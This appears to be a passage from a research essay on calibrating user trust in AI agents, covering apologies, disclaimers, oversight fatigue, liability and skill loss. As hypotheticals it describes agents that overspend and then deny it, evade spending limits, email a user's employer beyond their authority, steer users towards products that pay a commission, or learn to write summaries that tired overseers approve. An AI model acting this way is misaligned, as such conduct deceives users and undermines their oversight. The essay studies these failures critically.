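These experiments measure which response restores the most trust, but not whether that much trust is warranted. If an agent overspends and then convinces its user that it didn't, the denial restores her trust but makes it less accurate. The denial is also a second failure of integrity, and she may discover it from her bank statement.

Whether an apology should restore trust depends on whether the fault remains. Suppose an agent has just mishandled a routine bill. The user thinks it equally likely that the error was a one-off, and the agent will get 95% of future bills right, or that the agent has a lasting fault and will get only 60% right. She should expect it to get 77.5% right, slightly below her threshold of 80%. If the agent would apologise in either case, she learns nothing from the apology and should still pay the next bill herself.

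An explanation can be better evidence if she can check it. The agent might say that the supplier changed its payment form on Monday, and that one other bill was affected. Suppose an agent without a lasting fault is three times as likely as an agent with one to give an explanation that turns out to be true. If she finds that the explanation is true, the probability of a lasting fault falls from 50% to 25%, and the expected success rate rises to about 86%.

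Changed behaviour is evidence too. Suppose that, instead of explaining, the agent prepares the next five bills for her to check, and all are right. The probability of a lasting fault is then

0.60⁵ / (0.60⁵ + 0.95⁵) = 9%

and she should expect a success rate of about 92%. Restoring her trust at this point is reasonable, whether or not the agent has apologised.

In practice, people may not recover so quickly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI was right. After the AI gave some wrong answers with high confidence, they kept betting less even after it stopped doing so, and they became worse at judging when it was correct. An apology that persuaded them to bet more would not have helped them choose which answers to bet on.

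People may also say they trust an AI less without changing their behavior much. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately introduced AI errors and measured how people's reliance changed. In that study, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. If users react this way to agents, a developer that reassures them after each failure could remove what little caution they had gained.

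A good repair also depends on what went wrong. If the agent lacked a skill, the maker can improve it or have it decline such tasks. If the agent evaded a spending limit, an enforced cap protects the user whether or not she believes its promise to behave. If the agent favoured a seller that pays the maker, the maker could refund the difference and stop taking the commission. An apology from the agent would help little, because the cause of the failure would remain.

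### Less trust or better judgment

A measure that reduces overtrust may do so just by making people trust everything less. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* provides a way to check, because it reports what people did with right advice as well as wrong advice. The results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, are:

| Version of the advice | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | Difference in percentage points |
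|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The last column is a simple measure of resolution, which is zero for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. Highlighting reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, so most of its effect was a general loss of trust. The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the balance between appropriate reliance and over-reliance.

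A general loss of trust does more harm as AI improves. Suppose a user disagrees with an AI's advice 100 times, and the advice is right 90 of those times. If she behaved like the people in the experiment, highlighting would lead her to reject about 13 more right answers and two more wrong ones.

The disclaimer's success needs confirming, because it came from two logic questions and the researchers doubt that a fixed message would keep working once users had seen it many times. None of the three versions significantly improved the balance when people estimated the contents of the jars. Making people calculate the answer themselves mostly led them to use less of the advice. When the advice was better than their own estimate, people moved towards it 91% of the time if it was plain and 67% if they had to calculate the answer. When it was no better, the figures were 85% and 57%.

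A fixed message also doesn't show users which advice to doubt. The disclaimer may have prompted people to compare the argument with their own reasoning, which they could do on a logic question. A disclaimer might not help someone whose agent has chosen an insurance policy she doesn't understand.

Telling people that an AI is overconfident also seems to lower trust more generally. Reviewing plans did not improve people's judgment of which to trust, and approving individual actions improved results on the trip without clearly improving calibration. The grid of alternative analyses made people defer less to extreme results, but the experiment had no right answer, so it could not test resolution. The grid may be most useful for showing a difference that only the user can judge, such as where the schoolchildren live.

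A warning can also apply to a particular case, as the disclosures of bias tested by Mehrotra and colleagues did. For example, an agent could mark the one bill in ten that it could not match to a supplier's record, so that the user could check that bill and let the other nine go through.

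## Is calibration the right goal?

An objection to calibrated trust can show either that calibration is limited, because it makes sense only for some decisions or prevents only some harms, or that designers and users should aim for something else.

### Decisions without a correct answer

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and he slips on the wet ground and injures his head. The tool deserved his trust on the question it answered, but that is little evidence of whether he decided well. He could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called a more experienced hiker.

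Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, a person knows the options and possible outcomes, and can in principle find out how likely each outcome is. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknowable, and the person may not be sure what she wants. For a personal agent, finding the cheapest internet contract at a given speed is close to a small-world problem, while advising its user on whether to leave her job and retrain as a nurse is a large-world one.

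According to Benk and Sokol, calibration assumes three things that large-world problems often lack. The first is a correct answer, without which nobody can say how often the agent is right. The second is a stable standard, but an AI can change its user's beliefs, preferences and goals. The third is a fixed decision, with the options and aims settled before the user asks whether to trust the agent.

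Suppose a user asks her agent to plan a quiet holiday in the mountains, but over a week of suggestions it persuades her that she would prefer a city. She goes to one and enjoys it. The agent served her new wishes but not her original ones, so no single level of trust fits both. Such a change could easily go unnoticed, judging by the specialists who adopted an agent's randomly assigned preferences and often felt that the conclusions were their own.

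Some decision theorists would reply that a vague task needs a better specification. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave the participant enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best choice. That information includes how the researchers will score the result. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 clearly met this standard in at least one condition.

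This approach also avoids judging the hiker's choice by his injury. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry. The hiker's choice was bad only if he could have known that another option was better.

Researchers can specify the task in an experiment, but Benk and Sokol argue that this removes the hardest part of many real decisions, working out the options and what matters. They say the framework of Guo and colleagues assumes known payoffs, so it works only once someone has settled the decision problem. Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers may study vaguer decisions, provided they describe what people do without calling it biased. Both sides therefore agree that nobody can score a decision without a definition of success, but they disagree about how much of the field's attention should go to decisions that lack one.

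A user can still calibrate her trust in parts of the agent's advice. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that when the outcome of a decision is delayed, people may have to check its assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the meantime. The user can check the tuition fees and the number of vacancies her agent reports, even though she can't look up whether she would be happier as a nurse.

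### Judging loyalty and restraint

The objection mostly doesn't apply to integrity. Suppose that while helping the user think about retraining, the agent emails her employer to ask about severance pay. Nobody can say whether she should leave her job, but the agent has clearly exceeded its authority. She can judge this without having decided whether to leave, as long as she has settled what the agent may do. Even so, those limits can be unclear or change. The students who regretted letting an agent send an email had told it to send one, and an agent could persuade its user to widen its authority.

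Researchers can only partly test an agent's benevolence when they don't know which advice is best. They can test whether payments influence its advice. For example, they could ask it many times which of two cities a user should move to, and attach a commission to each city in turn. If it recommended the first city 70% of the time when that city paid and 30% when the other did, the payment would be changing its advice. But this test would not reveal an unpaid agent that urged the user towards a life that didn't suit her. To judge that, someone would have to know what is good for her, which may be an open question in a large-world problem.

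The objection therefore applies mainly to calibration as a standard for an agent's ability at open-ended tasks. Benk and Sokol make a similarly limited claim, opposing calibration as a general-purpose approach without saying that trust is irrelevant. For large-world problems, they want AI to help people work out their aims, their options and how to decide. An agent could begin by asking the user what she dislikes about her job, but she would still need some idea of whether its questions were steering her.

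### Who has to do the checking

Even when a task has a correct answer, a user may not be able to keep checking whether the agent got it right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to pursue her own goal, follow what the agent is doing and judge each request for approval, while the agent produces material faster than she can review it. As she delegates more, she also gets less practice at the work and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this the irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

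Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research and report no new experiment. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from programmers' accounts of their own fatigue. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a similar pattern among hospital staff who plan radiation treatment with an AI that was working well. One physicist always checked the AI but reported sometimes doubting their own judgment when they disagreed with it. The researchers also saw signs of lost skill in an informal exercise where they asked a couple of staff to make a plan without AI.

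If a user gets worse at checking, her trust can become less accurate even though the agent stays the same. In the earlier example of disputed bills, a user who caught 90% of the agent's mistakes gained an average of 3.8 per bill. If she later catches only 50%, she loses an average of 1 per bill. She also sees only half of the failures, so the agent appears to succeed 85% of the time instead of 70%. That is above her threshold of 80%, so she may stop checking and lose an average of 5 per bill.

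Training could make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a model may learn to produce the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. They do not show that this has happened with agents.

They also consider the reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions she has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

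Even a skilled user has limited time to check an agent's work. If her agent does 50 tasks a week and each takes two minutes to check, she spends 100 minutes a week on supervision, which reduces the time the agent saves her. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court recently refused to put a similar burden on users. The court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. An agent's actions are usually harder to check than a summary.

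Mitchell and colleagues want developers and the organisations that deploy agents to share the work. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or group related actions into one review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly work without AI. But someone who uses an agent at home has no employer to organise this and no colleague to take over.

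One of their suggestions could help her more. A developer could plant known errors in the agent's proposals and withdraw them before they take effect. If she caught three out of ten, she would learn that she was probably missing most of the agent's real mistakes, which she can't learn from her own record. Mitchell and colleagues caution that employers could misuse this kind of monitoring for surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

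This objection limits what anyone can reasonably ask of users. Calibrated trust helps a user decide which accounts to connect, how much the agent may spend and which kinds of task to give it, but she can't be the main safeguard against every wrong step.

### Better agents, checks and liability

If users can do only so much, it might be better to put the effort into making agents trustworthy. But users benefit from a better agent only if they notice the improvement. Suppose an update raises the agent's success rate on disputed bills from 70% to 95%. A user gains 10 from a success, loses 40 from a failure and does no checks. Her average gain per bill depends on what she believes:

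| Her belief about the agent | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 70% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| It succeeds 95% of the time | −5 | 7.5 |
| Whatever is true at the time | 0 | 7.5 |

The first user never delegates a disputed bill, so she does not benefit from the developer's work. The second benefits from the update but lost money until it arrived. The third user's calibrated trust spares her that loss, but she has to do the work herself until the update. Calibration does not make a poor agent useful, and it does not protect an employee whose company requires her to use the agent, or the people who receive the agent's emails.

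Users who check AI products can give developers a reason to improve them. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model repeated interactions between users and AI developers. A developer saves money by making an unsafe product but risks a penalty. Users can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or decide based on what they observe. Some users check every time at first, then only occasionally once they have seen enough good behaviour.

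In one version of the model, a developer earns 4 per round from each user over ten rounds, safety costs 0.5 per round and the penalty is only 0.1. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from a user who checks and leaves after the first round. If a share m of users check and the rest always adopt, safety pays when

3.5 > 3.9(1 − m) + 0.39m

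which means when m is more than about 11%. A minority of careful users can thus protect everyone else. But checking costs them something, so each would prefer to leave it to others. In Bashir and colleagues' simulations, developers all became safe when checking was cheap. At a higher cost, they alternated between safe and unsafe, and when checking was very expensive, users gave up on the product.

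Bashir and colleagues conclude that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough. In their model, however, regulation alone can work, because a penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers behaving safely even if no user ever checks. This result depends on unsafe developers incurring the penalty automatically, whereas in practice someone has to catch them. The model also leaves out developers who behave well until users stop checking.

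Regulators also need a reason to do their job. In an earlier model, from *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), regulators always did better by cutting corners unless someone rewarded good work or users considered their reputation. When users trusted AI only under regulators with a good record, effective regulation could emerge, provided it wasn't too expensive. So users who can't assess their agents may still do some good by calibrating their trust in the institutions that oversee them.

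Liability can reduce the need for trust, depending on who has to pay. If the agent's maker had to refund 30 of the 40 that a failed bill costs the user, her delegation threshold would fall from 80% to 50%. But *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that ordinary agency law holds the principal, the person an agent acts for, responsible. Without that rule, other people would not want to deal with agents. If courts treated the user as the principal and a failure made her owe another 40 to someone else, her threshold would rise to 80/90, or about 89%.

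U.S. law on this is unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts say existing law may not cover agents that go rogue.

Safeguards could replace calibration for some tasks. If agent makers reliably repaid every loss, users could try almost any agent without knowing how good it was. But a user who never learns that her agent passed over a cheaper contract won't ask for a refund. For unnoticed failures like this, better agents and outside checks matter more than her trust or her right to sue.

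### Accurate trust and lost skills

A user can judge perfectly what her agent can do and still come to depend on it too much. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes overreliance (relying on AI beyond what it can do) from overdependence (a pattern of letting it replace one's own judgment and learning), and either can occur without the other.

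In one of the randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some participants solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant. The assistant already had the correct solutions, so they had good reason to rely on it. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, these participants got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems (20% vs. 11%).

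Liu and colleagues screened out weak participants, which may have exaggerated that gap because people in the AI group could pass the screening with the assistant's answers. A second trial, which first tested everyone without AI, found a smaller gap (71% versus 77%) and no clear difference in skipping. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the difference in scores. The trials lasted only about 15 minutes and did not test whether the effect persists.

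Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a mathematical model to explore what might happen over a longer period. Let h be a person's skill, a the AI's skill and q the share of tasks she delegates, all between 0 and 1. Her skill and her delegation change over time as follows:

dh/dt = h(1 − h)[(1 − q)(1 − h) − Δqh]

dq/dt = κq(1 − q)[(1 − h)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, her skill grows with the tasks she does herself and declines with those she delegates, and Δ sets the rate of decline. In the second, she delegates more whenever the AI performs better than she does, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. Her reliance therefore follows the AI's actual performance.

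The user ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. Suppose she and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5, and Δ is 2. If she starts by delegating more than a third, she eventually loses her skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, that threshold is at most a ninth. A better AI can therefore make her more likely to lose her skill.

Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, and they assume that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect. Their user also looks only at current results. A more far-sighted one could count the loss of practice as a cost of delegating. If she values the practice from a task at S, delegating is worthwhile when

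p > (L + S) / (G + L)

If the gain is 10, the loss is 40 and S is 5, the threshold rises from 80% to 90%, so she would still delegate routine bills to an agent that succeeds 95% of the time. If S were 8, the threshold would be 96% and she should pay the bills herself, even though her estimate of the agent is just as accurate.

Few people would value practice at paying bills that highly, and some skills are not worth keeping. Ibrahim and colleagues think that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about critical reasoning and judgment, which people also need in order to evaluate what an AI tells them.

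Dependence can also weaken a user's leverage over the agent's maker. In the earlier example, steering the user towards a worse product was profitable for the maker only if the commission was more than $38. If she can no longer manage without the agent, and leaves only half the times she notices the steering, any commission above $19 makes it profitable.

Calibrated trust helps someone who only wants her bills paid, because dependence on the assistant is just one more drawback for her to weigh. The goal is different for a student learning to work with fractions, who needs to be able to do the work herself. Even if she knows that the assistant is always right, she may be better off asking it for a hint rather than the answer.
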